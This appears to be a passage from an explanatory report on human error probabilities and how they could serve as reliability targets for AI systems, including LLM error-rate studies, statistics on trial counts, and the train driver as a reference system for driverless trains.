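The tasks don't match exactly, so small differences mean little. For instance, diagnosis in SPAR-H covers all the thinking behind a response, while in EMBRACE it is one step among many. The large differences may be partly due to digital displays, which are easier to read than dials, and on-screen controls, which can be awkward to adjust. The simulator figures for simple actions range from about 1 in 10,000 to 15 in 1,000, so "one in a thousand" is a poor summary of them.

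Even the simulator figures are quite uncertain. EMBRACE assigns an error factor of 10 to HEPs below 0.001 and 7 to those from 0.001 up to 0.006. By that rule, an HEP of 0.001 has a 90% range of about 0.00014 to 0.007, which is wider than the range for the THERP example with an error factor of 5. Errors this rare leave few cases to count, which may be why six of the information-gathering tasks, from reading a value to checking an alarm, have exactly the same probability.

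The analyst's judgement still matters too, especially about time. EMBRACE calculates the probability that a crew runs out of time as:

1 − Φ[ln(time available ÷ time required) ÷ 0.3403]

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and 0.3403 describes how much crews' times varied in the simulators. If a crew has 30 minutes for a job that normally takes 20, the error probability is 0.12. An analyst who thinks the job normally takes 15 minutes will get 0.02. Two analysts using the same data can therefore get answers that differ almost sixfold because their time estimates differ by five minutes.

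### Does an error have a probability of its own?

Some critics think better data would not solve the underlying problem. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, objects to assigning an action its own error probability and then adjusting it for the circumstances. He argues that the circumstances largely determine what people do. His method, CREAM, therefore starts with working conditions.

The adjustments in other methods give this objection some support. In SPAR-H, the time available can by itself change the error probability for diagnosis by a factor of 1,000, so an analyst learns little from the starting value of 0.01 until the conditions are known.

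Adhikari and colleagues go further and question whether "error" is a suitable thing to count. They argue that errors are socially defined, so an action that one person finds reasonable may look like a failure to another. A sensible decision can also turn out badly by chance.

Zimolong's factory experiment shows how this can affect an HEP. The participants had some incentive to keep a machine running and finish more parts, and they couldn't know exactly when it would break down, so some of the "errors" were probably deliberate gambles. If the factory had rewarded output differently, the HEP might have changed even if the participants were just as competent.

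Defenders of HEPs can accept much of this. An HEP is a probability under stated conditions, and an analyst who describes those conditions properly already takes context into account. Defenders can also reply that risk decisions rarely need a precise figure. In Kirwan's test, most analysts could broadly distinguish more likely errors from less likely ones, and most teams in the US study put the accidents in nearly the right order.

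The earlier water tank example shows why that can be enough. If the operator's HEP were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the design with an automatic valve and a backup operator would fail on 0.0002 of demands instead of 0.00002, and the design with a single hand-opened valve would fail on about 0.1 instead of 0.012. The first design would still fail about 500 times less often, so the owners would make the same choice.

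Adhikari and colleagues also favour this use of human reliability analysis. They think it is arguably most useful when a rough ranking of the possible errors helps people improve a design. They worry more about using it to estimate a total failure probability for decisions such as licensing, where overconfidence in the model leads to overconfidence in the estimate.

A reliability target for an AI system is much closer to the licensing case, because the regulator has to compare the system's failure rate with a particular number. That number can be wrong even if the tasks are ranked correctly. The target also needs to state the conditions, including the time available and the quality of the displays, because the operator's HEP could be ten times higher under some conditions than under others.

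### What the uncertainty does to a comparison

Consider a developer who claims that an AI system is twice as reliable as the operators because it fails on 0.0005 of attempts and their HEP is 0.001. Assume that the AI system's failure rate is known exactly and that 0.001 is the median of a lognormal distribution, as in THERP. The probability that the system is better than the operators at all is then:

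Φ[ln(2) ÷ σ]

Here σ comes from the error factor, as in the earlier conversion of medians to means. The results for several error factors are:

| Error factor of the operators' HEP | Probability that the AI system is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 10 | 69% |

With an error factor of 10, a system that fails half as often as the published HEP has nearly a one-in-three chance of being less reliable than the people it replaces, and a system that fails twice as often has the same chance of being more reliable than they are. Any uncertainty about the system's own failure rate would weaken both comparisons further.

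To be 95% sure that the system beats the operators, the regulator would have to require a failure rate at the bottom of the HEP's 90% range. That is a third of the published HEP if the error factor is 3, and a tenth if it is 10. This is one possible basis for a safety margin, but it covers only the uncertainty in the operators' HEP.

Whether an AI system meets its target could depend as much on the choice of analyst as on the choice of system. If two competent teams can use the same method and get HEPs of 0.001 and 0.01, a developer has an obvious reason to prefer the higher one. An AI system with a failure rate of 0.005 would fail five times as often as the operators by the first estimate, but half as often by the second. A regulator could reduce this problem by settling on the HEP, and the reasons for it, before anyone tests the system.

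Another solution is to measure the operators and the AI system on the same tasks. But if the operators' error rate is 0.001 and the system's is 0.0005, each would need about 47,000 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Software could perhaps manage that many, but reactor crews could not. For a harder task, on which operators fail 10% of the time and the system 5%, about 430 attempts each would be enough. Direct comparison is therefore more practical for tasks that operators often get wrong than for routine ones with an HEP near 0.001.

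A rough HEP can still be enough for a comparison when the gap is large. If an AI system fails once in 20 attempts at a task with a published HEP of 0.001, it is almost certainly worse than the operators. Even with an error factor of 10, the upper bound for the operators is 0.01, and the system's failure rate of 0.05 is five times that.

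## How do the error rates of current AI systems compare?

AI systems can now carry out some narrow, repetitive steps with a lower error rate than any human error probability (HEP) in the operators' tables. On whole jobs, such as handling an airline's refunds, the systems tested up to mid-2026 still failed far more often than once in a thousand attempts. Nobody appears to have published an AI error rate for control-room work that can be compared directly with an operator's.

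Most of the evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), which generate text a piece at a time, and agents, which are LLMs connected to software tools that let them do things like change a booking. An LLM usually chooses partly at random among likely continuations, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Its error rate can therefore be expressed as a probability, like an HEP.

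### How many trials would prove one in a thousand?

A developer who claims that a system errs less than once in 1,000 opportunities needs about 3,000 trials without an error. To see why, suppose that the true rate is exactly 0.001. The chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is 0.999ⁿ, and the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

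A developer needs about 3,000 trials without an error to claim with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.001, because a system with an error rate of 0.001 or worse has at most a 5% chance of completing that many without one. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n error-free trials is about 3 ÷ n. If the system makes one error, the developer needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim, and with two errors, about 6,300.

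This calculation needs far fewer trials than the 47,000 per side required to compare two measured rates, because it treats the operator's human error probability as fixed. But if that probability has an error factor of 10, a regulator who wants a tenfold margin to allow for it would need 30,000 trials without an error.

A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.0005, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. For an 80% chance of passing, its true error rate can be no higher than about 1 in 13,000.

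The trials must also be independent and cover the situations that come up in the job. A system that reads the same clear gauge correctly 3,000 times may still fail whenever the glass is dirty. Whoever marks the answers must make mistakes much less often than once in 1,000, or the test will mostly measure the marker's errors instead of the system's.

### A million steps without an error

The lowest error rate comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

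The researchers gave the LLM a written procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return the next move and the new position. Each step was a separate call, so the model had no memory of earlier steps beyond the prompt. Each call is fairly close to an operator carrying out one line of a written procedure.

They first estimated the error rate per step from a random sample of steps. The results in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* include:

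| Model | Error rate per step |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.0018 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, low randomness | 0.0022 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, higher randomness | 0.0040 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.057 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.36 |

The two best results in the table are close to the HEPs of 0.001 to 0.003 that SPAR-H and THERP give for simple actions. But the worst model made errors 200 times as often as the best on the same task, so no single error rate describes current AI systems, even for a step this simple.

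An error rate of 0.0022 would still produce about 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle. The researchers therefore asked the model for several answers at each step and accepted one only when it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If e is the error rate of a single answer, and all the wrong answers happen to agree with each other, the error rate after voting is:

eᵏ ÷ (eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ)

For e = 0.0022, this gives:

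| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0.0022 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 0.000005 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 99% |

With a lead of three, GPT-4.1-mini solved the puzzle without error. The system also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

The formula predicts about one error in 93 million steps. If the steps are independent, the run's million error-free steps show only, by the 3 ÷ n rule, that the error rate is below about one in 350,000. That is still lower than one in 100,000, the bottom of the usual range of human error probabilities.

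Voting is a form of recovery, however, so the figure to compare with an operator working alone is the 0.0022 from before the vote.

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the developer's own account, suggests using the approach in hospitals, factories and government. Those settings are much less orderly than the puzzle, where the procedure covers every case, the position is always known exactly and each step has one correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether LLMs could follow instructions for a very long time, and left the harder problem of deciding what to do for later research.

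### Errors that voting cannot remove

The voting formula assumes that a model that gets a step wrong once will probably get it right next time. This was mostly true in the Hanoi experiment, but one step needed 18 votes. On that step, the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, much as an operator might misread a confusing display the same way each time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle in which such errors were decisive. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces of each colour. The researchers again supplied the strategy, and the models made almost no errors on most steps, but in the larger versions of the puzzle o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few hard steps wrong more than half the time.

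Voting increases the error rate on steps where a model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model gives that answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, voting until one answer is three votes ahead will select the wrong answer 77% of the time.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose one model has an error rate of 0.6 on one of the 195 moves and never errs on the others, while a second has an error rate of 0.003 on every move, which gives about the same average. With voting, the first model fails at the puzzle 77% of the time and the second fails about six times in a million.

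In the experiment, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces of each colour, but working one isolated step at a time failed on larger versions. Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini as far as 13 pieces by having it plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, which let it detect moves that would lead to trouble. This helps less when all the answers make the same mistake, because the system then accepts it without looking ahead.

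Long tasks are demanding even when no single step is hard. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model computes an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint of some data, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another. The paper presents its result as evidence that compounding errors don't necessarily defeat LLMs on long tasks. A system with an error rate of 0.01 per call would complete all 196 calls correctly only 14% of the time, while one with an error rate of 0.001 would do so 82% of the time. But one error-free run is still compatible with an error rate of up to 0.015 per call.

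### Refunds, bookings and other whole jobs

Customer service is closer to what clerks do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and issues refunds, changes bookings or processes cancellations. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files.

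The airline tasks show how easily marking errors can distort a measurement. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26, the agents' measured accuracy improved significantly.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers scored its consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful attempts at a task. An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, scores 1 for it. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

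Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents that could do a task often failed on another try, even with the adjustable randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. An operator with an HEP of 0.001 for a whole task would complete it five times in a row 99.5% of the time, while an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would do so only 59% of the time.

Over the two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability score also covers how well an agent copes with changes in conditions and how well its stated confidence matches its results, so it is not an error rate.

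The changes in conditions resemble performance shaping factors. The agents coped well when the researchers made software tools fail at random, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The study reports such effects as the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps. For an agent that normally succeeds 90% of the time, a score of 0.95 means that errors rise from 10% to 14.5%, but for a system that normally errs once in 1,000 attempts, it would mean 51 errors in 1,000.

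The tests are also too small to confirm a low error rate. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 trials, so even if an agent never failed, the results would show only that its error rate was below 2.3%. If repeats of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 26 independent trials and the limit rises to 11%. For GAIA, the two limits are 0.36% and 1.8%.

Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. In the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, though another LLM judged the violations and could have made mistakes.

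### Following procedures in a plant

Researchers have started testing LLMs on nuclear plant work, but their measurements are hard to compare with an HEP. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) assesses whether an LLM can reach a reliable standard on the exam for US reactor operators. The exam tests knowledge of subjects such as reactor physics and emergency procedures. A human candidate can pass with some wrong answers, but the share of wrong answers does not measure the probability that a licensed operator will close the wrong valve.

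In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o received live readings from a test rig and advised on how to start it up. It recommended changing the controls in steps of 5%, with a 30-second hold after each, and asked for more information when the situation was ambiguous. This shows that an LLM can give sensible advice, but one successful start-up could happen at almost any failure rate.

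*A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) puts LLM agents in charge of emergency decisions in a simplified plant built with a video game toolkit. Operators in a real control room have far more to read and operate, so an error rate from this setting would be hard to apply there.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses groups of LLMs to re-enact the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Ten of 23 valid Three Mile Island runs and ten of 19 valid Chernobyl runs matched the historical record on five measures of team behaviour. Because the real crews made serious errors, a run is successful if it resembles the accident. The study contains one ordinary error rate. In 8 of 50 runs (16%), an LLM wrote its report in a format the software couldn't read, which made the result unusable. This happened more often in the Three Mile Island runs, which were longer.

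In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM-based assistant with a realistic control-room simulator. The assistant works out steps for the operator and requires human approval when it estimates that the risk is too high. Xiao and colleagues argue that giving an LLM unrestricted authority to act in a nuclear plant would be unsafe. A test of this arrangement measures how the operator and assistant perform together. That may be more useful to the plant, but it does not give an error rate for a system that replaces the operator.

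### What would METR's time horizons imply?

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning the model would complete about half of the tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon was about 3 hours.

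To illustrate what these figures could imply for a target of 99.9%, we can draw a logistic curve through the two points. Such a curve makes the logarithm of the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of the task length rises:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × ln(16 hours ÷ task length)

At 3 hours, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b = ln(4) ÷ ln(16 ÷ 3) = 1.386 ÷ 1.674 = 0.828. For 99.9% success, the odds are 999 to 1, and ln(999) is 6.907. The task has to be shorter than 16 hours by a factor of exp(6.907 ÷ 0.828), or about 4,190. Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, so the task can last about 14 seconds.

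| Success rate | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 99% | 3.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the data, not measurements. If the 80% horizon were 3.1 hours instead of 3, the task length for 99.9% success would be 16 seconds. The 50% horizon is even less certain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If it were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3, the curve would be flatter and the length for 99.9% success would fall to less than 3 seconds. A more capable model would then appear less reliable on short tasks, which is a good reason not to trust the curve for tasks that short.

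METR's tasks are also mainly software work, and a few faulty tasks could produce failures unrelated to the model. Still, the calculation illustrates that a horizon of many hours at 50% success reveals little about reliability at 99.9%.

### Do models already make fewer errors than people?

Whether AI models now err less often than humans, as people in the AI industry sometimes claim, depends on the task and on which humans the models are compared with.

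Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that people sometimes informally quote human performance as 95%. They think the figure probably comes from tests such as recognizing images or answering questions that should be trivial. An AI system with a 4% error rate would beat this baseline, but its error rate would be 40 times the one SPAR-H assigns to an operator's simple action and four times the one for ordinary diagnosis.

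The people who provide baselines for AI tests are rarely trained operators doing their own jobs. Experts are expensive and have little time, and tests that suit software often consist of short, separate questions, which people must answer without colleagues, familiar equipment or a chance to correct mistakes. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that if a person fails 5% of the time and fails to correct 5% of those errors, the final failure rate is only 0.25%. METR does use skilled people, but mainly to measure how long tasks take, so its time horizons do not include a human error rate to compare with the model's.

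The claim is probably true for the Hanoi steps with voting, since few people could make a million moves without a slip. It has little support for the airline tasks, where even the newest agents were inconsistent and the study had no human clerks for comparison. For reactor operators, the available studies don't show whether it is true.

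## How have railways used the train driver as the standard for driverless trains?

Railways have used the train driver as a standard mainly in research and in guidance for developers. European law lets a developer justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one, and two researchers at a German government institute argue that the existing system can be a human driver. But there is still no agreed figure for how well drivers spot obstacles on the track, the hardest part of their job. A simple assumption is that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours. This can be consistent with a study of accident records, which suggests that drivers fail to avoid nearly nine collisions in ten.

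Driverless metros are already common. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025) counts more than 80 lines in 48 cities. Metros run on closed tracks, but people, animals and fallen trees can get onto an open main line. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trains in Australia, but they cross desert and, as Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) note in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, don't need to detect obstacles. Elsewhere, a driverless train needs another way to watch the track, and developers hope to use cameras, other sensors and machine learning.

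### Three ways to show that a risk is acceptable

The developer of such a system has to assess its risks under Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. For each hazard, the developer can use one or more of three methods:

- **Code of practice:** follow recognized rules, such as a technical standard, that already control the hazard.
- **Reference system:** compare the new system with a similar one whose safety is already accepted.
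- **Explicit risk estimation:** work out how often the hazard could cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and show that the result is tolerable.

In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) consider these options for systems that monitor the track. They find no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning, in railways or any other industry. Metros can serve as a reference for only a few of the safety goals because their tracks are protected. That leaves explicit risk estimation or a comparison with the driver.

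A reference system has to meet four conditions. The right-hand column shows how a driver might meet them:

| Condition | Train driver |
|---|---|
| Has an acceptable level of safety, proven in use, and would still qualify for approval | Railways already run with drivers |
| Has similar functions and interfaces | Cameras do the work of the driver's eyes |
| Works under similar operational conditions | Same speeds and kind of line |
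| Works under similar environmental conditions | Same light, weather and terrain |

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a driver can qualify as a reference system. They stress that the functions need only be similar, so a machine does not have to do everything a driver can. The developer lists the driver's functions, such as detecting an object and deciding whether it is an obstacle, and compares the machine with the driver on each one. They consider ordinary colour cameras similar enough to the human eye for a fairly simple comparison. If the machine's sensors are not similar to the eye, the developer has to show at least the same level of safety using another reference system or one of the other two methods.

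Tagiew and Balaji work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), part of the Federal Railway Authority, but their paper is not an official position. The DZSF commissioned the ATO-Risk project to work out how much risk is acceptable in automatic train operation (ATO). In 2021, the project's planners expected many hazards to need an explicit risk analysis because no codes of practice or reference systems existed for them. They were willing to use proven metro systems as references where the conditions were comparable.

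The planners and Tagiew and Balaji disagree less than it seems, because the planners were considering driverless operation as a whole, while Tagiew and Balaji make their case for one function at a time. Tagiew and Balaji also cite ATO-Risk's 2023 final report in support of treating the driver as a reference system.

The condition that the reference system must be acceptably safe is a harder problem. Experience has shown that a railway with drivers is acceptably safe, but not that drivers are good at avoiding obstacles, because much of the safety may come from signals, fences and level crossings.

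### One driver, three figures

According to Thomas and Conrad, simple approaches assume that a driver has a human error probability (HEP) of 10⁻³ per hour, or one error in 1,000 hours. Although it is called a probability, this figure is an hourly rate, and it means little without a definition of error. If any dangerous misreading of a camera image counts as an error, the target is very strict, because a system that analyses ten images a second could make only one error in 36 million images. Thomas and Conrad think the hourly figure would lead to fairly demanding targets for machines.

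Lahneche and colleagues used accident records from a region of Europe to estimate how often drivers avoided collisions. Drivers avoided an estimated 28% in good visibility, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%, but only about 12% in all conditions.

The same records also allow an hourly estimate. The region had 921 accidents from January 2022 to January 2024 and about 700 train trips a day. If a trip takes 1.5 hours, as Lahneche and colleagues assume, the trains ran for about 800,000 hours. If drivers avoided 12% of possible collisions, the 921 accidents were the other 88%, so there were about 1,040 obstacles in all.

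| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per hour | 921 ÷ 800,000 | 0.0012 |
| Collisions per obstacle | 921 ÷ 1,040 | 0.88 |
| Share of collisions avoided | 1 − 0.88 | 0.12 |

The drivers had only about one collision in 870 hours because obstacles were rare, not because they usually stopped in time. This rate is probably close to the assumed 10⁻³ per hour only by coincidence, since it includes collisions no driver could have prevented and leaves out harmless errors.

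On this network, a target of one missed obstacle in 1,000 hours would be very loose. An obstacle appeared about once every 770 hours, so a machine could miss three out of four obstacles and still meet the target.

An HEP per obstacle would be another different measure. Suppose it is 0.001 when the driver can see the obstacle clearly and far enough ahead to stop. If that is true of only 120 in every 1,000 obstacles, the driver will avoid nearly all of those 120 and hit the other 880. The same driver then has an HEP of 0.001, avoids 12% of collisions and, on this network, has about 0.0012 collisions an hour.

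An attentive driver can still hit most obstacles because trains take so long to stop. If the driver takes two seconds to react and the train then slows by 0.8 metres per second every second, it needs about 100 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 540 metres from 100 km/h and 1,320 metres from 160 km/h. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji summarize, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres and a car at 300 metres by day, but either at less than 60 metres at night. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who brakes on seeing a person 240 metres ahead would still be going nearly 80 km/h on reaching them.

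### How reliable is the 28%?

Railways record collisions but seldom record the obstacles that drivers avoid. Lahneche and colleagues therefore had to estimate how many obstacles there were. Their calculation is easier to follow with counts instead of probabilities:

1. Of the 921 accidents, 611 had a usable location. About 206 of these happened by day on straight track, and the other 405 happened at night or on curves.
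2. Trains did 41.55% of their running by day on straight track and 58.45% at night or on curves.
3. Assume that drivers can never stop in time at night or on a curve. The 405 collisions there then represent 405 obstacles.
4. Assume that obstacles are equally common in all conditions. There were then 405 × 41.55 ÷ 58.45 = 288 obstacles by day on straight track.
5. Drivers hit 206 of those 288 and avoided 82, or 28%. The 82 are 12% of all 693 obstacles.

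The interval from 16% to 40% allows for chance variation in the accident counts, but not for mistakes in the two assumptions, which could matter more.

Drivers can probably avoid some collisions on curves. Lahneche and colleagues set the threshold for a curve at a radius of 10 kilometres, which is a very gentle bend. Over 500 metres of such a curve, a straight line of sight is never more than about 3 metres from the track, so a driver in open country could see along it. The researchers acknowledge that visibility depends on the curve's sharpness and surroundings. If drivers avoided 10% of collisions at night and on curves, the estimate for good visibility would rise from 28% to 36%, and the overall figure from 12% to 21%.

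The assumption that obstacles are equally common could be wrong in the other direction. If they were 40% more common at night and on curves than by day on straight track, the accident counts would be the same even if drivers had avoided nothing. Wild animals were among the most frequent obstacles in the records, and they may well be on the tracks more often after dark.

Four of the six researchers worked at Futurail, a Munich company that develops technology for self-driving trains. A low figure for drivers helps such a company's product compare well, though the researchers state their assumptions and call for others to test them.

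The share of collisions avoided also omits the benefit of braking too late to prevent a collision. Lahneche and colleagues point out that even a late emergency stop lowers the collision speed and the risk of derailment. A machine that avoided the same 12% of collisions as the driver but braked less in the other cases would be more dangerous.

### Measuring drivers in a simulator

Tagiew and Balaji consider safety records the most realistic source of figures for driver performance, followed by experiments with drivers and then human reliability analysis. However, railway operators are reluctant to publish their safety records. ATO-Risk's final report contains a table of human error probabilities from a human reliability analysis, covering different cases of obstacle detection.

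The DZSF funded experiments in a project called ATO-Sense. In them, 43 qualified drivers drove simulated trains and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube near or on the track. The researchers told the drivers that they would not hit the cubes and did not have to brake. Eighteen drivers used a simulator at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), and 25 used one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). After cleaning, the data contained 711 decisions, 287 from TU Berlin and 424 from DLR.

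The researchers varied four conditions:

- the speed of the train (40, 100 or 160 km/h)
- the size of the cube (90 or 180 centimetres)
- the contrast between the cube and its background (high or low)
- the train protection system, which can intervene if a driver passes a signal or goes too fast. The driver had the German PZB system, the European ETCS system or none.

Each cube appeared when the train was about 800 metres away. For every decision, the data include the reaction time, the distance to the cube when the driver responded and the time left before the train would reach it. Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) report in *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* that size, contrast and type of speed had significant effects on reaction time, and that size mattered at least twice as much as contrast.

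When it first appeared, a 90-centimetre cube looked almost 1.8 times as large in the DLR simulator as in the one at TU Berlin. A real cube of that size, 800 metres away, would look about as large as the one in Berlin. Because size had a strong effect, drivers at DLR may have reacted faster than they would on a real line, and a machine that had to match them would face a stricter test.

Drivers' reaction times can be converted into an HEP if there is a deadline for reacting. With the braking rate used above, a train at 100 km/h needs about 480 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If an obstacle appears 800 metres ahead, the driver has about 11 seconds to react. The HEP for stopping in time is then the share of drivers who take longer than that or never react. At 160 km/h, braking takes more than 1,200 metres, so no driver could stop in time.

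Calculating that share also requires knowing how many cubes the drivers missed altogether. Tagiew and Balaji say that neither the project report nor the cleaned data includes this number. They suggest working it out from the raw data or doing more experiments.

If every driver had completed every route, the drivers would have passed 756 cubes, so 45 records are missing. If all 45 were missed cubes, the drivers would have missed 6%, which is a rough upper limit. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the gaps look like lost runs. On DLR's PZB route, for example, all eight combinations of conditions have 23 records instead of 25, as they would if two drivers' results had been lost. Even if the drivers had missed none in 711 attempts, the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.4% by the 3 ÷ n rule.

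The drivers also knew that cubes were coming, and on one route in Berlin they met eight in less than half an hour. In the accident study, a driver would meet an obstacle about once in 770 hours. Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that obstacles are less common in reality. A driver who has seen nothing on the track for months may well react more slowly, or not at all, so the simulator results probably show drivers close to their best.

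### Targets for the machine

The proposed targets for machines have come mainly from explicit risk estimation. Thomas and Conrad report that ATO-Risk's final report, by Braband and colleagues, set targets for selected driving functions ranging from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Each level is a band of tolerable failure rates for a machine's safety function, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

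Another German project, safe.trAIn, built on that work and considered a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. If each obstacle counts as one demand, the machine may miss one obstacle in 100. That would mean one missed obstacle about every 77,000 hours on the network in the accident study, or about every 7,700 hours on a line with ten times as many obstacles.

This target measures detection, while the drivers' record of hitting 88 obstacles in 100 measures collisions, so the target may be less strict than it looks. Many of those 88 collisions happened because the driver saw the obstacle too late to stop. A machine that detects 99% of people, but only once they are within 240 metres, would also hit most of them at 100 km/h. The target therefore has to include a distance as well as a probability.

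A 1% target is also much easier to test than the 0.1% often used for operators. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a developer would need about 300 staged obstacles without a miss, instead of 3,000. Meeting 300 real obstacles on the network in the accident study would take roughly 230,000 hours of running.

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and focused on detecting people and large objects in front of regional trains. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that it aimed to show how a safety case could work, not to complete one. According to TÜV NORD, which assessed the example safety case, the system did not yet meet its functional requirements, in particular the 600-metre detection range. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a train travelling at 100 km/h could just stop within that distance.

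A target for missed obstacles also needs a limit on false alarms, because a machine could avoid missing any obstacle by braking far more often than necessary. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the usual safety goals. The share of collisions avoided does not measure how often drivers brake without reason, so a regulator would need a separate figure for that.

European work on the technical requirements is also unfinished. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) identifies safety requirements for three main modules of an automatic train, including the one that drives it. The designers still have to add these requirements to the system specification, and the safety team did not know whether anyone had planned the time and staff for this work.

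### What DIN SPEC 91516 provides

DIN SPEC 91516, from the German standards institute DIN (2025), is the closest thing to an official method for measuring drivers' performance. It lists the driver's functions and describes how to measure performance on each. It covers comparisons by probability of failure (on demand or per hour), reaction time and distance, and the rate of avoided accidents. Its sample measurements include human reliability analyses of predicting collisions, detecting signals, recognizing damage and talking to the traffic controller.

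DIN SPEC 91516 is not a full standard. DIN's procedure for such documents does not require all interested parties to take part, and Tagiew and Balaji hope that better data on drivers will help turn the document into a full standard. It also does not set the performance values a driverless train would need for authorization. A developer can use it to choose a measure and find examples of how drivers perform, but still has to justify a target to the authority that approves the train.

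## What is the case for accepting AI that matches or beats the human operator?

An AI system that errs no more often than the operator it replaces does not raise the risk, provided that nothing else changes. Where human error does a lot of harm, as on the roads, refusing a better system also leads to more deaths. These points make a strong case for parity, at least as a minimum.

Road traffic is the best place to test the case, because driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles among human drivers. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, reports that up to June 2026 its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Nobody can yet show a similar reduction in deaths, and some people could face a higher risk even if the average risk falls.

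### Replacing one part of a system

In the water tank example, replacing the operator, who fails once in 100 demands, with an AI system that fails once in 200 would halve the chance that the tank goes without water, from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000. Similarly, in much larger fault trees that contain only ANDs and ORs, lowering one probability while the others stay the same can never raise the probability at the top of the tree.

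The argument doesn't depend on operators being especially reliable. Engineers designed plants to allow for human mistakes, which is one reason to have both an automatic valve and an operator. Roads have crash barriers and speed limits for similar reasons. Someone who accepts the tank with an operator who fails once in 100 demands, but rejects it with a machine that fails once in 200, needs a reason other than the failure rate.

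The argument for parity assumes that replacing the human operator with an AI changes nothing else, but there may well be another relevant difference, such as errors that copies of one model share.

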